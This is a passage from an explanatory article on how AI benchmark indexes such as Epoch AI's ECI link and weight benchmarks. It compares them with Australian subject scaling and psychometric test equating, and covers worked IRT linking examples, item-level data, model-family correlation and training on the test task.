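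Queensland's scaling also gives each subject a slope. An unusual subject gets a flatter line, which pulls its best students' scaled results towards the middle, whereas an unusual benchmark in the ECI gets a shallow slope or a high noise level, so it has less influence on the models' estimated capabilities.

The ECI in effect weights benchmarks automatically, unlike New South Wales, which gives all of a student's counted units equal weight. A benchmark's influence on the ECI grows with the square of its slope. For a model with an ECI near 145, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML if both were equally noisy. This weighting reduces the influence of uninformative scores, but it also favours whatever most of the benchmarks have in common. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that excels at something else may get a low ECI,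 as Epoch AI acknowledges for highly specialised models.

As a partial remedy, Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the relevant benchmarks alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to estimate difficulties, slopes and capabilities together again with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none in that field.

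The ECI's error model estimates how far a result might be wrong. The Australian states make no such estimate and convert marks as if each were exact. That is understandable when a university has to admit one of two applicants whatever the margin of error, but someone comparing AI models can leave a close result undecided.

Like New South Wales's maximum marks, the S-curve also limits the credit for a top result on an easy test, but it doesn't penalise strong performers as maximum marks do when they lower the total of a strong student who comes top of a weak group. In the ECI, full marks on an easy benchmark barely raise a strong model's estimated capability and don't lower it, because the curve already predicts full marks for that model.

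Finally, the ECI has no maximum, whereas an ATAR cannot exceed 99.95, however far ahead the best student is. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point gain at any level multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 by 2.2. But the steps are equal because of the choice of curve. The straight line with cut-off ends fits about as well and would space some models differently, so the benchmark scores alone are not enough to establish that the steps are equal.

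### An index that averages its benchmarks

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index avoids the linking problem because the company runs the same evaluations on every model itself and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis announced version 5 on 27 October 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in four categories, with each category worth 25%. The last column shows results for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, from a snapshot by Raschka, who writes about language models.

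| Category | Evaluations and their weights | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 40.6 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | 18.9 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | 13.0 |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 31.7 |

The average of the four is 26.0, allowing for rounding, which is the model's score on the index. Every model is given the same tests, so none can score higher because its tests were easier. The company also controls the testing conditions, and anyone can trace a change in the overall score to a particular evaluation.

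But the index contains no estimate of difficulty. Mistral Large 4 scored 13.0 in science and 40.6 in knowledge work, but we can't conclude that it is worse at science, because the science tasks may be harder. An evaluation's effect on the ranking also depends on how much models' scores differ, not just on its stated weight. If two evaluations each have a weight of 10%, and models differ by up to 50 points on one and 5 on the other, the first can separate models by 5 index points and the second by half a point. New South Wales prevents this by standardising raw marks before doing anything else.

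AA-Briefcase, one of the nine evaluations, tests models on long office projects. Its scores aren't percentages but Elo ratings, like those in chess, calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes 0.25. The company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so later comparisons don't change the total. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings because its curve needs scores between 0 and 1.

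A fixed set of tests also needs replacing as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights in June, four months before version 5. Such a revision can change a model's average even if the model is the same, and the company has to run older models on the new tests to keep them in the ranking. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark and keep the old scores, as long as enough models have scores on both the new benchmark and existing ones.

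## What is lost by linking whole benchmarks instead of questions?

The ECI uses one score per model on each benchmark, however many questions the benchmark contains. Testing bodies that produce several forms of one exam often link them through shared questions. Benchmarks seldom share questions, so evaluators can't simply copy this method. Results on individual questions would still help evaluators, because a total score can hide faulty questions and uneven difficulty.

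### How shared questions link two exam forms

Suppose group 1 sits one form of an exam, group 2 sits another, and some items appear on both. A testing body can link the forms in three steps.

1. Estimate every item's difficulty and slope, separately in each group. The calculation needs a zero point and a unit, so the software usually sets each group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A shared item therefore looks easier in the stronger group.

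2. Find the stretch, A, and the shift, B, that turn the shared items' difficulties in group 2 into their difficulties in group 1.

3. Apply A and B to all the other difficulties and abilities from group 2.

The simplest way to find A and B is the mean-sigma method, named after the mean and the standard deviation (sigma):

A = standard deviation of the shared difficulties in group 1 / standard deviation in group 2

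B = mean of the shared difficulties in group 1 − A × mean in group 2

An ability or difficulty x from group 2 then becomes A × x + B. Slopes must be divided by A (Lee and Ban, 2007, *Comparison of Three IRT Linking Procedures in the Random Groups Equating Design*).

| Shared item | Difficulty in group 1 | Difficulty in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
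| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.894 | 1.118 |

Here A = 0.894 / 1.118 = 0.8, and B = 0.1 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.5. A test-taker from group 2 with an ability of 1.0 has an ability of 1.3 on group 1's scale. An item that only group 2 saw, with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 1.2, converts to a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 1.5. The test-taker has a 23% chance of success on this item both before and after the conversion.

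The four items in this example line up perfectly, but real estimates contain errors. Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, simulated two groups of 500 students and two 20-item forms with ten items in common. The correct values were again A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, but the mean-sigma method gave 0.51 and 0.45. Much of the error came from two easy items, whose estimated difficulties were −3.3 and −2.5 in group 2 but −0.9 and −0.8 in group 1. Without them, A would have been 0.68.

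The Stocking-Lord method is less sensitive to such items. It chooses A and B so that the expected total scores on the shared items match as closely as possible at every level of ability. In Briggs's simulation, it gave 0.67 for A and 0.49 for B. Lee and Ban report that earlier research favours methods of this kind.

Testing bodies can also avoid calculating A and B by fixing the shared items at their group 1 values when they analyse group 2, or by analysing both groups together and treating the items each group didn't see as missing. Epoch AI's joint fit is similar to the second option, but uses whole benchmarks instead of items.

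The shared items anchor the link, so their quality limits how good it can be. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) repeats a long-standing recommendation to use at least 20 items, or 20% of the test. The items should also resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty, and appear in similar positions on both forms.

### The common English paper in New South Wales

New South Wales links English Standard and English Advanced through exam questions common to both courses. UAC's 2015 report describes Paper 1 as entirely shared, but the 2025 papers had only some questions in common. Once the marks are on one scale, the same raw mark gets the same scaled mark whichever course the student took.

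The shared questions provide evidence that ordinary subject scaling can't. Suppose the Advanced students are much stronger than the Standard students in English but only slightly stronger in everything else. The shared questions would show the full gap in English, but ordinary scaling would understate it because it compares the two groups mainly through their other subjects.

The state once used shared content more widely. In the decade after 1976, it introduced a common core for related courses at two levels, also to put their marks on one scale. A common core only makes sense for courses in the same subject, because no question could fairly test both chemistry and music.

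### When can one score replace another?

Putting two tests on one scale doesn't make their scores interchangeable. Moses gives six conditions for equating, the strictest form of linking, and AI benchmarks violate most of them. Holland and Dorans compiled these conditions in 2006 from the work of Lord, Kolen and Brennan, and other specialists.

| Condition | What it requires | Two typical AI benchmarks |
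|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same thing | One may test coding and the other visual puzzles |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, aids and scoring match | Settings and software often differ |
| Equal and high reliability | Both tests are precise, and equally so | Benchmarks differ greatly in length |
| Equity | At every ability level, it makes no difference which test someone takes | Fails if one benchmark is saturated and the other isn't |
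| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group supplies the data | Fails if some models specialise |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score | Can hold |

Moses describes the conditions as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. Lord argued in 1980 that, strictly speaking, only perfectly reliable scores can be equated. A testing body can still link tests that don't fully meet the conditions, but the result supports weaker claims.

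| Kind of linking | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | The tests have similar but not identical content | The SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests |
| Vertical scaling | The tests cover similar content but differ in difficulty and in who takes them | Mathematics tests for successive school years |
| Battery scaling | The tests measure different things in the same population | The separate tests within the ACT |
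| Prediction | Some people took both tests, and the aim is to estimate one score from the other | Estimating SAT scores from a preliminary test |

Australian subject scaling is closest to battery scaling, except that students choose which tests to take. The ECI is harder to classify because its mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to FrontierMath, resemble a vertical scale, while the whole collection resembles a battery. Neither kind of scaling produces interchangeable scores, so an evaluator can say that two models have the same ECI but shouldn't treat a coding score as a substitute for a mathematics score that corresponds to the same ECI.

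How well linking whole benchmarks can substitute for linking questions depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. According to Moses, Dorans recommends a concordance only if the scores correlate at 0.866 or more, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, knowing one score reduces the uncertainty in predicting another by only about a third.

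### What an average hides

The ECI's S-shaped curve can mislead if a benchmark contains two very different kinds of item. Suppose half its items have a difficulty of −3 and half +3, each with a slope of 1. If an evaluator tests only models with abilities between −1 and 1 and fits one logistic curve to their scores, the best curve has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.20.

| Ability | Score on the easy half | Score on the hard half | Actual total | Single curve |
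|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 73% | 87% | 69% |

The curve fits the first three rows almost perfectly. The total score hardly changes across those rows, because the models already get nearly all of the easy half right and can't yet do much of the hard half. Fitting this slow progress gives the single curve a shallow slope, so it predicts that slow progress will continue. For a model with an ability of 4, the curve predicts 69%, but the model scores 87%.

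The mistake becomes more serious when an evaluator uses the curve to estimate ability from a score. A score of 87% corresponds to an ability of about 9, more than twice the true value. Scores on other benchmarks would lower the estimate, and refitting the curve with the new score would help, but no single logistic curve matches all five rows. An evaluator with results for each question would immediately see the two groups of questions and could fit a separate curve to each.

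The example is extreme. If the difficulties were spread evenly between −3 and +3, a curve fitted to the same three abilities would predict 92% at an ability of 4, close to the true 95%. Whole-benchmark curves therefore work reasonably well when question difficulties are spread smoothly, but badly when a benchmark combines a set of routine questions with a set of very hard ones.

Using totals also makes the index depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. If a model's estimated score on the index is 150 from a coding benchmark and 160 from a mathematics benchmark, and both count equally, the combined estimate is 155. If the mathematics benchmark's owner then publishes it as two halves that each give an estimate of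 160, the combined estimate rises to about 157.

Fitting individual questions would remove this problem, because each question counts once however the questions are grouped. But long benchmarks would then dominate. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) combined 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. MMLU supplied 14,042 of them, about a third, while GPQA Diamond supplied 198, or 0.5%. Few people would want graduate-level science to count for so little, so an evaluator would still have to choose weights.

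### Faulty questions and questions that suit some models

Errors in a benchmark are also easier to see in item-level results. Testing bodies check each item's discrimination, which is the correlation between test-takers' results on that item and their scores on the other items. This correlation should be clearly positive, because stronger test-takers should do better.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied this check to 567 MMLU questions that 66 models had answered. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near or below zero, and on two of these, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. A wrong answer key could cause this, because the best models would give the right answer and be marked wrong. So could ambiguous wording, or a question about a skill that the other questions barely test. With 66 models, the discrimination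 of a question unrelated to ability would typically differ from zero by about 0.12 by chance, so a slightly negative value is a reason to inspect the question, not proof that it is faulty.

Epoch AI's rescaling for known error rates corrects the top of the scale but leaves the faulty questions in place. An evaluator who knew which questions were faulty could drop them and recalculate every model's score without rerunning the benchmark.

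The same paper found a less obvious fault in a set of about 1,000 simple deduction questions from bAbI, an older language benchmark. A typical question says that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, then asks what Jessica is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right. If the questions all tested deduction, they should have formed one group, but they formed three, divided largely by correct answer. One group contained only questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained almost only questions with the answer "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name.

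A sound question can also be harder for one group than for equally able people in another. Test specialists call this differential item functioning. In the earlier table, suppose a fifth shared item had a difficulty of 0 in group 2 and 2.0 in group 1. Based on the other four items, its difficulty in group 1 should be 0.5, so it is 1.5 units too hard for that group. Keeping it in the anchor would raise A from 0.8 to 1.08 and B from 0.5 to 0.91, which would place the group 2 test-taker with an ability of 1.0 at 2.0 on group 1's scale instead of 1.3. Moses therefore recommends checking shared items for this problem and considering removing those that show it.

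Ho and colleagues could look for such differences only between whole benchmarks. Claude models did better than the ECI's method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Results on individual questions could show whether these gaps occur across a whole benchmark or come from a few types of question.

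### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

Researchers have fitted IRT to individual benchmark questions for several years, often to save money. tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al., 2024) used it to estimate a model's score from a small selection of questions. Later studies covered more models, fitted more complex curves or chose questions adaptively.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, put 22 data sets on one scale by estimating an ability for each of 172 models and a difficulty for each of 217,268 questions. They hid a fifth of the answers and tested how well these estimates predicted which of them were correct. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Their AUC was 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

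Giving each model a separate ability on each data set raised the AUC only to 0.87, which suggests that one number per model captures most of what matters. A high AUC is only modest evidence for a single ability, though, because much of the predictive success came from knowing which questions were hard rather than which models were strong. Adding a slope or a guessing level for each question didn't improve the predictions, probably because there were too few models to estimate these parameters well.

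Zhou and colleagues used neural networks and answers from only 12 models to estimate four numbers per question (its difficulty, its slope, and the lowest and highest chances of success). The method correctly predicted 80% of the test answers. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for traditional ways of fitting the same curve. Question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0, so even the hardest questions were too easy to separate those models.

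Twelve right-or-wrong answers per question are not much data for estimating four numbers. The researchers checked the estimates by refitting random subsets of the questions, and the results correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.95. But every refit used answers from the same 12 models, so the check can't show whether a question would have the same difficulty and slope with other models.

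Once researchers have estimated the questions' difficulties, a new model doesn't have to answer all of them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fixes each question's difficulty and slope, then finds the ability that best explains the new model's answers. Two models can therefore answer different questions and still be placed on the same scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) chooses questions for each model as the test proceeds, using five benchmarks, including WinoGrande and GSM8K. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or when the model reaches the maximum number of questions. If every question had a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 45 questions, and reaching 0.1 would take 400.

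| Study | Data | Method | Reported accuracy or target precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 172 models, 22 data sets, 217,268 questions | One difficulty per question | AUC of 0.83 on hidden answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 models, 11 benchmarks, 41,871 questions | Four numbers per question, neural networks | AUC of 0.85, with 80% of test answers predicted correctly |
| *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* | Five benchmarks | Questions chosen for each model | Target standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |

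None of this creates a common-item link between benchmarks that share no questions. Truong and colleagues still connect their data sets through models with results on more than one of them, as the ECI does.

Some studies from 2026 are closer to what testing bodies do. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed panel of models to build a reusable anchor set for each category of question. A question qualifies if at least one model in the panel succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. The method can then place new questions on the same scale. The anchor set works poorly for a future model much stronger or weaker than the panel, so the method generates extra questions near that model's level.

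*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) links separate search queries rather than benchmarks. It treats documents as test-takers and marking criteria as items. The same criteria apply across queries, so they fix the zero point and unit for each query's scores. Evaluators could try this on long tasks that have no questions in common but share criteria such as factual accuracy, although a criterion may be harder to satisfy in one task than in another.

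*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) addresses the assumption of a single ability. For questions that combine text and images, it separates a model's ability to use the text, the image, and both together.

The shortage of models remains a problem for all item-level methods. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise item estimates than the large samples available in human testing. Even if we knew every test-taker's ability exactly, the standard error of a question's difficulty would be 0.04 with 3,000 students, 0.15 with 172 models and 0.58 with 12 models. These figures assume a slope of 1 and that half the test-takers answer correctly.

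The paper proposes getting more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct option, not just whether its answer is right. A model that gives the correct option 90% and one that gives it 40% may both choose it, but the first is more certain. This works only for multiple-choice questions, and only when evaluators can see the model's probabilities. The method combines these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers from other models.

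### Why item-level results are scarce

Every benchmark run produces a result for each question, but evaluators routinely discard these results after calculating the total score, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Ho and colleagues used total scores because question-level results were unavailable for many of the benchmarks they wanted to include. Some large evaluation projects release question-level results, but in different formats, so each research group has to collect and clean the data again.

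To show that a shared format is workable, the same position paper introduced OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Converting and checking the results takes work, but nobody has to run the models again. If every model had answered every question once, OpenEval would contain about 71 million responses, so it covers at most about 15% of the possible pairs of model and question. Each data set has responses from between 11 and 252 models. Another repository from 2026 is Every Eval Ever, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites.

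The main argument against releasing item-level data is that the questions may leak into the training data of future models, which can then score well from memory. Leaks of the shared items that link old models to new ones would be especially harmful. Suppose there are 20 shared items, the stretch A is 1, and leaked answers make five of the items three units easier for the new models. The items' average difficulty in the new group falls by 0.75 units, so every new model appears 0.75 units more capable than it is. If all 20 items leak and become three units easier, the error is three units.

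Replacing leaked questions also takes a lot of work, because models have to answer the new questions before anyone can estimate how hard those questions are. Truong and colleagues dropped questions with answers from fewer than 30 models. By that standard, replacing 1,000 questions would take at least 30,000 new answers, in addition to writing and checking the questions.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) accepts that private benchmarks reduce leaks, but objects that their owners alone control access, updates and scoring. The position paper on item-level data suggests compromises, such as giving access only to verified researchers, holding back some questions, or releasing the data after a fixed delay.

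Evaluators could link benchmarks question by question without releasing the wording, because IRT requires only a record of which model answered which question and whether the answer was right. A benchmark's owner could publish a table of numbered questions with a 1 or a 0 for each model. Outsiders could then estimate difficulties, find questions with negative discrimination and look for questions that suit one developer's models. They would need the text only to find out why a question gives odd results, as with the animals in bAbI, and the owner could show them those questions in private.

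## Does the scale depend on which models are tested?

A link between two tests should be the same whichever test-takers supply the data. In the four-student example that introduced the New South Wales equations, changing two marks breaks this rule. P and Q took Easy and Middle, while R and S took Middle and Hard. Suppose R and S specialise in whatever Hard tests, so they keep their Hard marks but score 20 points lower on Middle.

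| Student | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | |
| Q | 80 | 50 | |
| R | | 40 (was 60) | 60 |
| S | | 50 (was 70) | 80 |

The equation for Easy becomes:

e = [(e − 10) + (m − 5) + (e + 10) + (m + 5)] / 4 = (2e + 2m) / 4

This simplifies to e = m, and the same steps give h = m for Hard, so all three scaled means are equal. The 20-point gap between Easy and Hard has disappeared, even though the questions are the same.

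A test's scaled mean should fall when weaker students take it, so a fall in Hard's scaled mean isn't wrong in itself. But the value of a particular mark should stay the same. Comparing the specialists with two students who are 20 points weaker on both papers shows the difference. Marks on Middle keep their raw values throughout.

| R and S are | Their Middle marks | Their Hard marks | Scaled value of a 60 on Hard |
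|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 60 and 70 | 60 and 80 | 55 |
| Weaker on both papers | 40 and 50 | 40 and 60 | 55 |
| Specialists | 40 and 50 | 60 and 80 | 35 |

Weaker students don't change the conversion, but specialists lower the value of a 60 on Hard by 20 points. Any generalist who later takes Hard loses those points too. The simplified version of the ECI has the same problem. Its difficulty for Hard falls from −0.27 to −1.10, which is the same as its difficulty for Easy.

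The relative difficulty of tests is stable across populations only if test-takers differ along one dimension, so that anyone who is better at one test is better at the others to a matching degree. Art students broke this condition in Bramley's simulation. If test-takers differ along several dimensions, the scale can still be stable as long as the mix of specialists stays the same, but it then describes only that mix.

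### Do AI models differ along one dimension?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for the main dimensions in benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. Burnham included benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores.

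The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. A model scores high on this component by doing well across the benchmarks, so Burnham interprets it as general capability.

The second component had weights of both signs.

| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
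|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | A factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Models with high values on this component are good at long practical tasks for their general level, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The statistical evidence for the component is weak, because it was barely larger than the second component that random data would produce. Burnham also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns that related models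 share.

Other evidence supports this. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, which Ho and colleagues call weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the coding advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

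Differences like these can distort a benchmark's estimated difficulty. Suppose only Claude models have been tested on a new coding benchmark, and they code as well as typical models 3 points above them on the index. The fit would then put the benchmark's difficulty 3 points too low. An estimate based on that benchmark alone would also put a typical model from another developer 3 points too low.

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding doesn't seem to have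 made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, the relative difficulty of coding and mathematics benchmarks could change whenever developers shifted their spending.

How strong the general dimension appears also depends on which models are tested. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which suggests that most of what benchmarks measure is general. But it warns that testing models with a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

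A simple formula shows the size of this effect. Let G be the standard deviation of general ability among the models, and S the standard deviation of the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated, then:

correlation between two benchmarks = G² / (G² + S²)

With G at 20 and S at 10, the correlation is 0.8. If an evaluator keeps only the models from a single year and G falls to 10, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though the models are just as specialised. A single scale is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models several years apart than for ranking this year's best.

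Researchers using different samples have also found different numbers of dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one group found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one that year.

### Four abilities instead of one

Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty suits both groups. This problem was the starting point for the four-axis extension of the index, published in 2026. To put people and models on one axis, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

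The extension gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, along with a difficulty, d, and a guessing score, g. With σ as the S-curve from before:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

When scores depend on more than one ability, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, and which of two benchmarks is harder depends on who takes them. Suppose one benchmark uses only the first ability and another only the second, each with a weight of 1, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing. A test-taker with abilities of 2 and −1 should score 88% on the first and 27% on the second. Someone with those two abilities swapped should get the two scores swapped.

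The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did. But the comparison included human test-takers, for whom a single axis works worst, so it probably overstates how much the extra axes help when comparing only AI models.

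The data were too sparse to determine the axes by themselves, so repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. One partially ordered the human groups, for example by treating experts as at least as good as generalists at everything. The other treated each new release in a model family as likely to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

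The legacy axis may reflect when models were tested as much as it reflects a distinct skill. Evaluators last ran its purest benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the newest models have no direct results on this axis.

### A few hundred related models

A state can rely partly on large student numbers and routine to keep its mix of students steady. Epoch AI's set of models is much smaller, and people choose each model individually.

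| | Queensland, 2025 | Epoch AI's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 59,919 students | 264 models |
| Who is in it | Nearly everyone with a result that can count | Models that someone chose to test |
| How members are related | Classmates share teachers | Relatives share training data, methods and sometimes parameters |
| Preparation | A common syllabus for each subject | Varies by developer and often secret |

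For their 2025 data, Ho and colleagues focused on highly cited models and left out systems that developers built around one benchmark. A little over half of their models met Epoch AI's criteria for notable models, such as a large training cost or more than a million monthly users. These choices are sensible, but other sensible choices could produce a population of models with different strengths. QTAC has little room for such choices, because it counts even students who don't qualify for an ATAR.

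Many of the models are also related. A developer may release one design in several sizes, tune each size to follow instructions and update it a few months later. It may also train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation). Related models tend to have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If four of them fail a question because the same topic was missing from their training data, the four failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

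*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, offers direct evidence that models from the same developer share weaknesses. Its makers chose questions that tricked a panel of models from five developers, which could have made the test unfairly hard for those developers' other models. To check, *M-GATE* rescores each developer's models on questions that tricked at least two of the other four panel members, so the developer's own panel model plays no part in the selection. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.12, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the panel model itself, so the developer's other models shared its weaknesses.

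Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related observations contain. If N models come in equal families of k, and r is the correlation between relatives' deviations from their expected scores, then:

effective number of models = N / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 60 models come from six families of ten, how much they tell us about a benchmark's difficulty depends on r, the correlation between models in the same family. They count as 60 independent models when r is 0, about 11 when r is 0.5, and only six when r is 1. Students aren't fully independent either, but there are far more of them. Queensland's 13,850 biology students would still count as about 2,900 independent students if they sat in classes of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 within each class.

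An evaluator who ignores these relationships will report margins of error that are too narrow. Adding more versions of the same model narrows them further but adds little evidence.

### When models train for the test

Students in a subject all prepare from the same syllabus, but AI developers each decide how closely to match training to a benchmark. If this training helped every model equally, the benchmark would look easier and the models' relative positions would barely change. But uneven preparation turns some models into specialists, like R and S.

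Ho and colleagues looked for this in their comparison of benchmarks that leading developers do and don't report. The gap of 0.12 capability units in favour of the reported ones equals about 3 points on the public index, or a fifth of a year's progress at 0.55 units a year. (The paper says a sixth, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that it found after April 2024.)

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor benchmark and averaged 0.22, so chance often produces gaps this large. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. It would also miss any training that raised scores on reported and unreported benchmarks alike.

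Some models have practised a type of task, such as answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily seeing the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effect of this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

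Their next experiment shows how preparation can change a test's relative difficulty. Evaluators normally score ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In this format, older and newer models with equal computation scored within about a point of each other. When the researchers presented the same questions with the answers listed as multiple-choice options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. An evaluator who linked the two formats through older models would therefore rate multiple choice as much harder, relative to the usual format, than one who used newer models.

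Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as cheating. A model that has learned to handle multiple-choice questions really is better at them. But MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and this evidence suggests that a good part of the newer models' lead came from familiarity with the format.

A follow-up suggests that unequal preparation also explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same practice material. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all models identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

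| | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Variation in the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation in the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of pairs of models in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the extra training did not make the models artificially alike. Before that training, they measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text, and this was already a good indication of its ranking afterwards.

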